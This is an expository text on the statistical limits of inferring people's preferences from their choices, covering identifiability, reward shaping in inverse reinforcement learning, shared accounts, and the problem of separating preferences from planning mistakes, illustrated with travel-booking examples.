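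In the travel example, suppose that errors in the assistant's choice model could favour the rival by up to 0.1 nats per choice. The evidence against speed-first is 0.335 nats per choice, so at least 0.235 remains, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes at most about 20 choices on average instead of 14. The evidence against the milder rival is only 0.007 nats per choice, so the errors could outweigh it, and then more choices wouldn't help.

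When concepts vary continuously, the condition always fails for some rivals because, for any fixed error, some rivals have a smaller KL divergence from the truth. Xie and colleagues show that this has a limited effect on prediction, since the concepts that aren't ruled out predict nearly the same outputs as the true one. The resulting extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. That may be good enough for a recommender system, but it helps little if the goal is to learn the preference itself.

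Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replace the limit with a bound for a finite number of examples. They let c₁ measure how close to independent successive examples are (1 means fully independent), and c₂ is a lower bound on the probability of any token. Let K be the KL divergence between the true task and a rival over a whole example. Once the number of examples n is large enough, the likelihood ratio of that rival is below

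exp(−(n/2)(K − 8 ln[1/(c₁c₂)]))

with probability at least 1 − δ. "Large enough" means more than 16T² ln(1/δ) ln²(1/c₂)/K² examples, where T is the length of an example in tokens. The rival with the smallest K sets the pace for all of them.

The requirement that K exceed 8 ln[1/(c₁c₂)] is severe. One example can't provide more than T ln(1/c₂) nats, so examples of eight tokens or fewer never meet it. In the travel example, the rarest choice has probability 0.2, and 8 ln 5 is 12.9 nats, nearly forty times what the assistant gets from one choice. The paper's main theorem states the requirement without the factor of 8, but its proof relies on the lemma that includes that factor. Much of the severity comes from how the proof allows for delimiters and wrong labels. There is no such threshold when choices are independent and the choice model is correct.

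Allowing for wrong labels lets the bound of Wies and colleagues hold even if someone randomly flips the labels in the examples, because the inputs can identify the task without them. A preference learner could benefit similarly if price-first and speed-first travellers search for different flights, since it could then learn from the searches as well as the bookings.

### From similar predictions to similar preferences

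All of these measures compare predictions rather than the preferences themselves. *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (Birge, Li and Sun, 2022) connects the difference between predictions to the distance between preferences. In its model, a customer buys the best bundle of n products they can afford, and their utilities vary randomly from one purchase to the next. The preference θ consists of the average direction of the utilities and a number κ that measures how tightly they cluster around it. The learner sees prices, budgets and purchases.

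Their Theorem 1 does not assume that different preferences are distinguishable. After T purchases, consider all the preferences whose predicted distribution of purchases lies within

max(8, 8κ̄) × n ln T / T^(1/2 − α)

of the true one, where κ̄ is the largest κ the prior allows and α is any number from 0 to ½. They measure the distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is the least average amount by which one would have to shift outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. The posterior probability of this set goes to 1 in probability, and for any α below ½ the set shrinks. The posterior therefore concentrates on preferences that look like the true one, whether or not they are close to it.

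Corollary 1 adds what is missing. If every other preference is at a positive distance from the true one in its predictions, the posterior converges to the true preference. To get a rate, Birge and colleagues also assume a constant L > 0 such that, for every θ,

distance between predictions ≥ L × distance between preferences.

Dividing by L converts a bound on predictions into a bound on preferences. If L is small, large changes in preference barely show up in behaviour. Halving L doubles the bound on the error. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound falls at best like 1/√T, so offsetting that doubling takes about four times as many purchases.

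L depends on the questions. In the logit model with β = 1, a small change in the utility difference changes the choice probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.16 when p is 0.8, and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so questions whose answers are nearly certain lead to a tiny L. Birge and colleagues note that someone who can choose the distribution of prices and budgets should pick one with a large L, and can use simulation to check this. Their simulation with five products suggests that a positive L exists in that case. If the aim is only to predict purchases, L doesn't matter, and their Corollary 2 gives a bound without it when there are finitely many combinations of prices and budgets.

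The constants in these bounds are far too large for planning a study. With five products and κ̄ = 10, the distance in Theorem 1 is larger than any two bundles can be apart until the learner has seen about eight million purchases, even with the most favourable α. In simulations with five products and κ between 1 and 10, the bundles that Birge and colleagues predicted gave customers 95% to 99.9% of the best achievable utility. With 25 products, this fell to 57% to 69%, which they attribute to inaccurate sampling from the posterior rather than a failure of the theory.

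### Rivals arbitrarily close to the truth

When the list of candidates is finite, the smallest K gives a rate that holds for every rival. Wies and colleagues make the list finite by requiring every task to have a prior probability of at least a constant c₃, which allows at most 1/c₃ tasks.

The argument fails if the candidates include predictions of 0.75, 0.775, 0.7875 and so on, approaching the true 0.8. Each of these rivals has a positive K, so the odds of each go to zero, but the values of K have no positive minimum. After 656 choices, the expected evidence against the first rival is 99 to 1, while the second is still plausible. After any number of choices, some rivals will have lost almost none of their probability, so no single exponential rate applies to all of them.

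A learner can still hope to rule out every preference outside a given neighbourhood of the truth, but a smaller neighbourhood takes more choices. By the 99-to-1 standard, telling 0.8 from a rival 0.05 away takes about 656 choices, a rival 0.01 away about 15,000, and one 0.001 away about 1.5 million. These figures are for ruling out one rival at a time. The smallest difference a learner can detect after n choices shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

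The 1/√n rate comes from noise, since the evidence from a noisy choice is proportional to the square of the gap. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* shows that with noise-free comparisons, the error can shrink like 1/n. Suppose a traveller would pay exactly 40 dollars to save an hour and always chooses accordingly. Each offer rules out every value on one side of its price. If the prices vary randomly and regularly fall near 40, the nearest ones on either side approach 40 at a rate of 1/n. An offer distinguishes 40 from 41 whenever its price falls between them, and the chance of that is proportional to the gap rather than its square.

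## Preferences that no history can separate

Ruling out a rival that predicts 0.799 instead of 0.8 takes about 1.5 million choices. Other rivals predict the same probabilities as the true preference in every situation the user faces, so no history, however long, can rule them out.

### Equivalence classes

Two preferences are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of histories under the choice model. A preference's observational equivalence class contains all the preferences equivalent to it, and the preference is identifiable if it is the only member of its class. This definition does not depend on how much data the learner has. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) describes identifiability as whether the exact choice probabilities would determine the parameter, leaving aside statistical and computational difficulties.

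The class of preferences that no history can separate depends on the options as well as on the user. Suppose a travel assistant only ever sees its customer choose between nonstop flights. A customer who puts price first and dislikes stopovers then makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as one who puts price first and doesn't mind them. If the airline regularly offered a flight with a stopover, the two would no longer be equivalent.

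### What the prior settles for good

Let θ and θ′ be equivalent. Every history hₙ has the same probability under both, so Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | hₙ) / P(θ′ | hₙ) = [P(θ) / P(θ′)] × [P(hₙ | θ) / P(hₙ | θ′)] = P(θ) / P(θ′).

The odds between them stay at their prior value however long the history gets. If the posterior probability of the whole class goes to 1, the probability of the true preference θ₀ goes to

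P(θ₀) / P(class of θ₀),

which is its share of the class under the prior. This is less than 1 unless the prior gives the other members probability zero, so the posterior is not consistent at θ₀.

Suppose the assistant thinks its new customer is equally likely to be price-first or speed-first. From earlier customers, it also assumes that 30% of price-first travellers and 90% of speed-first travellers dislike stopovers. The customer is price-first and dislikes stopovers. After a very long history of choices between nonstop flights, the assistant is practically certain that the customer is price-first, but 70% sure that the customer doesn't mind stopovers. It will stay 70% sure of this mistake as long as all the flights are nonstop. A second assistant that assumed 70% of price-first travellers dislike stopovers would be 70% sure of the truth from the same evidence. The two assistants would predict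 the same choices between nonstop flights, and would keep disagreeing about stopovers however many of those choices they saw.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the same kind of limit for a broad class of models. The data narrow the parameter values to a region, and the prior determines how the probability is spread inside it.

The probability of a trait can change even if no choice tests it. The assistant started with a 60% probability that its customer disliked stopovers and ended with 30%, although it never saw a choice that involved a stopover. It learned that the customer was price-first and then applied its assumption about price-first travellers, which took it further from the truth. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) calls this kind of updating indirect learning. For models like this one, *Revisiting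 identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) divides the prior into a distribution over what the data can identify and a conditional distribution over the rest. The history updates only the first, so the second needs to be right from the start.

### Scale and temperature

Multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the logit probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every utility. A utility difference of 2.77 with β at 0.5 gives the cheaper flight the same probability as the price-first user's difference of 1.39 with β at 1. Choices therefore can't distinguish the price-first user from someone who cares twice as much but chooses more erratically.

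A learner can remove this ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a method that personalises a language model from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. The method starts with several versions of one model, each trained to score well on a single measure, such as imagery or brevity. It models the user's utility as a weighted sum of these scores, infers a posterior over the weights, and mixes the versions in proportion to the average weights.

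The choice probabilities depend only on w/τ, where w is the list of weights and τ is the temperature. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With that constraint, if w/τ is (1.2, 0.8), for example, the temperature must be 0.5 and the weights 0.6 and 0.4.

Making the weights add up to 1 is a convention, like measuring in metres, but ruling out negative weights is an assumption about users that would be wrong for a reader who wants less imagery. Shen and colleagues compared their method with an adaptation of another method, Spectral Souping, that allows negative weights. Simulated users preferred the adaptation's outputs in 14 of 15 comparisons across tasks and amounts of feedback. Allowing negative weights may not be the reason, since the adaptation also has no prior pulling the weights towards an equal mixture.

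Fixing the scale for each user doesn't make utilities comparable between users. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* gives the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10, and another who ranks them in the same order but rates them 7, 8 and 9. The first may feel more strongly about films or may just use more of the scale. An assistant booking one flight for two travellers who disagree would need to know which of them cares more, and requiring everyone's weights to add up to 1 merely assumes an answer.

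### Features that move together

Suppose an airline always charges 50 dollars for each hour saved. A customer loses *a* units of utility for every 50 dollars spent and *b* for every hour in the air. If two flights differ by an hour in length, the cheaper one is better by *a* − *b*, and if they differ by three hours, it is better by 3(*a* − *b*). Every choice therefore depends only on *a* − *b*. The customer might not care about time at all (*a* = 1.39, *b* = 0) or might care about it a great deal (*a* = 5, *b* = 3.61). In either case, the customer would choose the cheaper of two flights that differ by an hour with probability 0.8. With enough choices of this kind, the assistant could estimate *a* − *b* to any precision, but it could learn about *a* and *b* separately only by combining that estimate with its prior.

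Shen and colleagues prove the general version for their model. Each comparison has a contrast, the list of differences between the two outputs' scores. The contrasts seen so far cover some directions in the space of possible weights, and any set of weights can be split into a part that lies in those directions and a part at right angles to them. The second part doesn't affect the likelihood, so its distribution given the first part remains the same as in the prior. As with the stopovers, its overall distribution can still shift if the prior links the two parts.

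The number of directions covered can't exceed the number of comparisons, or one less than the number of weights, because the weights must add up to 1. For summaries of radiology reports, Shen and colleagues use 29 measures, which makes 28 directions. Ten comparisons leave at least 18 of them untested. A hundred comparisons could cover all 28, or only a few if the pairs of outputs keep differing in the same ways. Shen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that the posterior converges to the true weights and temperature if the contrasts vary in every direction, the comparisons are independent and the choice model is right.

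The simulations show how easy it is to mistake the prior's contribution for learning. Shen and colleagues drew artificial users from the method's own prior and checked how often its 90% intervals for w/τ contained the true values. The intervals did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals taken from the prior alone did just as well, at 89.8% and 89.9%, and were slightly narrower on average. Prior intervals have the right coverage whenever the users come from the prior, so good coverage in this test isn't evidence that the method learned anything from the choices. When the method was given a prior twice as concentrated as the true distribution of users, coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%.

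The choices did carry useful information. After 100 choices, simulated users preferred the personalised model to an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In sequential decisions, unlike the choices discussed so far, an action also determines which choices come next. Reinforcement learning describes such problems with states, actions, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The person tries to maximise the total reward, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour.

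Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and zero to states where the process ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a traveller flies from London to Sydney via Dubai or Singapore. The first leg is worth nothing on either route, and the onward flight is worth 10 from Dubai and 8 from Singapore. Discounted to the start in London, the routes are worth 9 and 7.2. If Φ is 5 in Dubai and zero everywhere else, the flight to Dubai becomes worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the onward flight 10 − 5 = 5, so the route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. A traveller who only cares about reaching Sydney therefore makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as one who greatly enjoys the flight to Dubai.

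The example works because the potentials cancel along the way, so shaping changes the total for any complete journey by −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from that starting point. Conversely, when the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, behaviour identifies the reward function up to a potential of this kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this converse to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues in 2021.

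If outcomes are uncertain and rewards depend on them, there is a further ambiguity. Suppose a connecting train is on time half the time. A traveller who gets 10 from a punctual train and 0 from a late one expects 5, and so does one with the strange preference for 0 and 10. Both behave the same way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution, since it moves reward between the possible next states s′ without changing the average. They work out which changes to the reward function a learner could never detect, even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data:

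| What the learner observes | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| The choices of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The choices of someone who makes logit-style errors | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete journeys | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and changes to steps that nobody can reach |
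| Noisy comparisons of parts of journeys | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of journeys | Always rescaling and changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

The first two rows assume that the learner has the person's choice probabilities in every state. If it has only the journeys, it also can't detect some changes to rewards in states that the person never visits.

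Comparing parts of journeys removes the ambiguity about Dubai. If the traveller chooses between a flight to Dubai and a flight to Singapore, with no onward journey, the original rewards predict an even split, while the shaped rewards predict Dubai 99% of the time at β = 1. Noisy comparisons are also more informative than error-free ones, which again don't show how strong a preference is. However, the results for noisy data assume that β is known. A learner that had to infer β couldn't detect rescaling from noisy data either.

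In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a consistency theorem that treats two reward functions as equal if they give every demonstration the same probability. Their method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function for a new task from a few demonstrations of it and from demonstrations on earlier tasks whose rewards are known. It estimates how likely a demonstration is under a candidate reward by looking for similar demonstrations under similar rewards.

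They assume that the set of possible reward functions is compact (closed and bounded) and that the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true one. As the number of demonstrations grows without limit on both the new task and the earlier ones, the posterior probability that the reward function predicts behaviour within any fixed distance of the true behaviour goes to 1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it identifies the reward function only up to its equivalence class, much as Birge and colleagues' first theorem guarantees only preferences that look like the true one.

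In one experiment by Mandyam and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, and only the top right corner has a reward. The average of the inferred rewards would send an agent to the correct corner, but it gives wrong values to some other squares. They attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 numbers with their method. Even a perfect estimator could get those squares wrong if the errors didn't affect the agent's behaviour. Their main measure of success, the reward an agent loses by following the inferred rewards instead of the true ones, does not count such errors.

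### One account, two people

Suppose two travellers share an account, and a coin flip determines who makes each booking. The price-first traveller takes the cheaper flight with probability 0.8 and the speed-first traveller with probability 0.4, so the account takes it with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. A single customer with a mild preference for cheap flights would do the same, and so would one person whose mood changes at random between bookings. If the same kind of decision keeps recurring, all three cases produce the same distribution of histories.

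*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses this problem for anonymous annotators who compare pairs of answers, but the mathematics also applies to a shared account. The paper scores the two possible choices +1 and −1 and defines persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average score. For the shared account, the averages are 0.6 and −0.2, so the variance is 0.16. One-off anonymous choices with the same overall frequency are compatible with any variance from 0 to 0.96.

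If the data identify which answers come from the same person, two answers per person are enough to measure the persistent disagreement, because it equals the covariance between them. Two bookings from the shared account on unrelated occasions differ 48% of the time, while two bookings from one sitting, presumably made by the same traveller, differ 40% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap must be half the persistent disagreement.

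A forced choice can also hide indifference. An even split between two flights might come from one traveller who wavers between them, from two who always disagree, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because the website won't let them skip the question. Offering a "no preference" button reveals how common indifference is. The right response depends on the cause of the split. The learner should average out wavering, personalise for disagreement, and ask indifferent people about something else. If two such cases produce the same anonymous choices, any procedure that relies on those choices alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues reliably identified the right response only when they had both repeated answers and answers given with the option to abstain.

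With more options, it can be impossible to tell what each person wants, even when two people clearly share the account. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example with four items, which here are flights A, B, C and D. In one couple, the first partner ranks them A, B, C, D and the second B, A, D, C. In another couple, the rankings are B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C. If the partners are equally likely to answer, both couples give the same distribution of answers to every question about two or three flights. But if someone picks A over B and both flights then sell out, an assistant should offer that person C in the first couple and D in the second. To tell which couple it has, the assistant would need to see the same person choose between A and B and also between C and D.

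Oh and Shah's method for separating types of user relies on several comparisons from each person. They prove that it works if the types differ enough and the comparisons connect all the items.

### When the ambiguity matters

Many ambiguities are harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless exactly when any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same answer to the question the learner wants to settle. If that question is how to act optimally in the environment where the data came from, most of the data sources they study are good enough.

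Recommending a film is an easy case because a recommender needs only the order of a viewer's preferences to find the best film. *Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) considers viewers who agree on which films are best but not on what deserves five stars. Its algorithms use only the possible orders. When viewers had different rating scales, these algorithms did better than methods that assume similar viewers give the same average ratings.

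In medicine, *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues, 2024) infers a patient's hidden state from noisy measurements to choose a treatment. Under its assumptions, the state can be recovered only up to an affine transformation, like a temperature reading in an unknown unit. Each treatment's expected benefit is linear in the state, so a regression on the recovered state adjusts for the transformation and still predicts the benefits correctly.

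Knowing only the order of someone's preferences is not always enough to determine their best choice, though. Suppose a traveller prefers a nonstop flight to a train, and the train to being stranded. If an airline offers a standby ticket with an even chance of the nonstop flight or being stranded, this ranking doesn't determine whether the traveller should choose the ticket over the train. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the traveller, the train is better than the ticket, which is worth 5 on average, but if the train is worth only 2, the ticket is better. This is why Skalse and colleagues don't include error-free comparisons among the sources that are good enough.

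Ambiguity is most harmful when the learner applies its inferences to a new situation. One of the two travellers values a punctual train at 10 and a late one at 0, and the other has the reverse values. While the train is on time half the time, both value it at 5. If it becomes punctual nine times in ten, the first values it at 9 and the second at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of expected rewards, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and produces those rewards wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. This result requires rewards that can vary with the outcome, because redistribution disappears if they depend only on the state and the action.

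*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if a learner has data from several environments whose transition probabilities are linearly independent, the inferred reward transfers to new environments even when the learner can't fully identify it.

Little new data may be needed to tell apart two customers of the airline that charges 50 dollars an hour. Suppose the airline starts selling a flight that is 50 dollars cheaper but two hours slower. The customer with a = 1.39 and b = 0 still takes the cheaper flight 80% of the time, while the one with a = 5 and b = 3.61 takes it only 10% of the time. An assistant that considers only these two possibilities, and thinks them equally likely, predicts 45%, whether it has seen ten choices at the old prices or ten million. The first choice at the new prices multiplies the odds in favor of the first customer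 by eight if it is the cheaper flight, and divides them by four and a half if it is not.

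## Telling what people want from how well they choose

The assistant can tell those two customers apart by a choice at the new prices because it knows how each of them turns a preference into a choice. Without that knowledge, new prices may not help. Suppose a customer always takes the more expensive of two flights. She may prefer expensive flights, or she may want to save money but consistently choose the wrong flight. Both explanations predict the same choice at any prices.

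Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they choose, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem.

### Planners and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by pairing a preference, represented by a reward function, with a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any preference into a policy (a plan of what to do in every situation). It is a choice model, but one that the learner has to infer along with the preference. To rule out any shortage of data, they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

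A pair fits if its planner turns its preference into the policy that the person really follows. Many pairs fit the customer with the expensive tickets:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | She takes the dearer flight whatever her preference |
| Tailored | To take the dearer flight | Perfectly |
| Perverse | Not to take the dearer flight | As badly as possible |
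| Reasonable | A comfortable flight at a fair price | Sensibly, except that she treats a high price as a sign of comfort |

All four pairs predict the same bookings, but they would lead an assistant to help in different ways. It would book the most expensive flight if it believed the tailored pair, book the cheapest if it believed the perverse pair, and compare the seats if it believed the reasonable pair.

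Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the indifferent, tailored and perverse pairs for any policy. They also prove a more general result, Theorem 1, that any preference, such as a wish to fly through as many thunderstorms as possible, fits any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the preference and always produces the observed policy.

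An assistant can learn about stopovers by watching its customer choose among flights that have them. It can't resolve the ambiguity between planners and preferences in this way, because it already knows what the customer would do in every situation. The potential cost is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some preference it can't exclude makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. (Regret is the value lost by not acting in the best way.)

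In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a preference R is

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over planners p. The learner can't calculate this without a prior over planners. All the pairs that fit predict the policy with certainty, so the odds between them stay at their prior values, as they do for any observationally equivalent preferences.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

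A natural prior gives simpler pairs more probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

The argument starts from the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its preference gives the policy, which adds only a few symbols to the program, and a few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair wraps the policy in a planner that ignores preferences. The tailored pair combines a preference that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Flipping the sign of both halves of the tailored pair gives the perverse pair. If these operations add at most c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits.

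The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-symbol name and all the others have enormously long ones, and computer scientists haven't agreed on a definition of a reasonable language that would rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which the operations have short descriptions. Including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't favor the reasonable pair either, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy.

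The sign flip can also be applied to the reasonable pair, which gives a customer who wants an uncomfortable flight at an unfair price and acts against that goal. If the flip adds at most 10 bits, and the prior halves the probability for every extra bit, the prior odds between the pair and its opposite lie between 1 to 1,024 and 1,024 to 1. The odds stay in that range however many choices are observed. Even in the best case for the reasonable pair, its opposite keeps about 0.1% of the probability that the two share, so the posterior isn't consistent.

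A probability of 0.1% might be tolerable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, which would remove that reassurance. Their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. A reasonable pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine, and the pair would have to specify the size of the effect for each. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple recipe for separating preferences from planners.

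These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest program that produces the same behaviour. If people store something like preferences and apply something like a planner to them, that program might contain the reasonable pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the reasonable one.

The best answer to this objection is that a reasonable pair determines how far each choice falls short of the best one. The policy alone doesn't contain this information, and the degenerate pairs don't need it because their shortfall is the same at every step. But the extra information would add little to the pair's complexity if a short program could calculate the shortfalls from the policy. No one has found such a program or proved that none exists. The conjecture therefore remains open, but the results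 about degenerate pairs and sign flips don't depend on it.

### Assuming that people choose fairly well

The usual response is to assume that people are roughly rational. This rules out the perverse pair but not the tailored one, in which the customer chooses perfectly. A learner that relies only on this assumption can therefore interpret every mistake as a preference.

Behaviour alone cannot refute the assumption that people choose nearly rationally, because any behaviour is perfectly rational under some preference. The assumption becomes testable if the learner also limits what people can want. Suppose it considers only price, duration and stops, and assumes that nobody likes paying more. If a customer keeps choosing the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights, the learner must be wrong about her rationality, about what people can want, or about both, but it can't tell which from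 her choices.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much inferring preferences depends on assuming that the agent is nearly rational. They simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They used six kinds of agent: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead, and two that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. They simulated each kind with and without random errors. The learner used a neural network to model how the agent planned, and had to infer both the planning and the rewards.

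Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. This assumption alone doesn't reveal what the agent wants, because an agent that maximises a reward on every grid behaves exactly like one that minimises the opposite reward. They therefore trained a network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour. Someone who planned perfectly with the inferred rewards would have earned 86% of the maximum on average. When the researchers skipped the imitation step, this fell to 3%.

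The network that skipped the first step still predicted behaviour better. For optimal agents, it predicted 72% of moves correctly on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 64% for the network that started out rational. The planners and rewards it found fitted together well, but the rewards themselves were nearly worthless, and its higher accuracy would not have revealed this.

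### Learning the mistakes from known preferences

If a learner is given what someone wants in some tasks, it can infer how that person plans and use the result in other tasks. Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 90% of the maximum reward on average. The figure was 80% when they trained the same network on the assumption of logit-style errors, and 67% on the assumption of perfect choices.

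The gain had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For biased agents that made no random errors, an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect choices earned between 88% and 99%, better than the learned planner in every case. But the exact calculation earned only 9% for some agents that made random errors, so the better method depends heavily on the kind of mistake. All the agents were simulations with fixed biases, so the experiment can't show how well either method would work for people.

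A travel company could try this on the customer with the expensive tickets by paying her to play a booking game in which she keeps whatever she saves. If she still chooses the more expensive flight, she is probably bad at saving money rather than fond of spending it. This inference assumes that she wants the money in the game, which is itself a claim about her preferences. It also assumes that she books her holidays the way she plays the game. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call strong because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

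The company could partly test the second assumption by checking whether the planner it learned from the first game still works in another game. It couldn't run the same check on her real holidays, because it is still trying to find out her preferences there.

### Modelling particular mistakes

A learner can also model specific mistakes and infer which of them a person is making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55 now. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44 now) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23), so they plan to wait for the larger sum and change their mind when day 30 comes.

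In one model, a person walks through a town to find lunch. A naive discounter sets out for the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner starts with a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, type of discounting and level of random error, and updates all of them together from the observed routes.

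In one example, the person ends up at the doughnut shop on two days and at the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour on the second day, when the person went to the café, looks like an effort to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to support the model much. Agreement with human judges also can't show that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs other standards.

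A known bias can even help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever they want, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the learner can infer the preference only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

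This approach assumes that the learner's list includes the real mistake. Data can then test which mistake on the list fits best. Suppose the assistant tells its customer that the cheaper flight has identical seats. If she switches to it, she probably had a false belief about comfort. But that conclusion depends on the learner excluding odder preferences, such as wanting the more expensive flight until somebody mentions the seats, which could also explain the switch. The sign-flipped version of each pair on the list would also do as well on the test as the original.

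### What people say and how they decide

The obvious approach is to ask the customer. If she says she wishes she spent less on flights, most people would conclude that her bookings are mistakes.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, replies that speaking is behaviour too. A learner has to decide whether a statement is sincere, so it needs a theory of how preferences lead to statements. In his optimistic case, people label a few examples, such as "this is a bias", and the learner generalises well enough to start making sense of psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases overlap too much for a few examples to separate them, and the learner reads a psychology paper only as evidence of what its author was likely to write. Armstrong doesn't settle which is right. Researchers could test how well a learner generalises to new labelled examples, but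 this would measure agreement with the people who labelled them.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often approve of more patience than they show. If the same preference underlies both the action and the approval, the difference must come from a bias in one or the other. Martin accepts that the learner would still need some outside information about what counts as a bias, though perhaps less of it. The comparison can show that the two differ, but not which is closer to the preference. The customer who wishes she spent less might be admitting a weakness, or saying what she thinks a sensible person would say.

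Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. In the first case, a program for Alice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half. In the second, the program would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. Reading the program would show what she wants if the reader knows what its variables stand for. For a human Alice, that means working out which activity in her brain stands for winning. Brain data might help, but the learner would again need assumptions to interpret them.

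### Two worlds with the same archive

Many assistants can't run experiments on their users and have only an archive of old messages and bookings. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a limit for this case. Suppose two possible worlds give the archive the same probability distribution, but the user's preferred action is a₀ in one world and a₁ in the other. Then any procedure that uses only the archive errs with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

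For the proof, let Q(a) be the probability that the procedure recommends action a. Since the archive has the same distribution in both worlds, so does the recommendation. The procedure is right with probability Q(a₀) in one world and Q(a₁) in the other. These add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2, however long the archive is.

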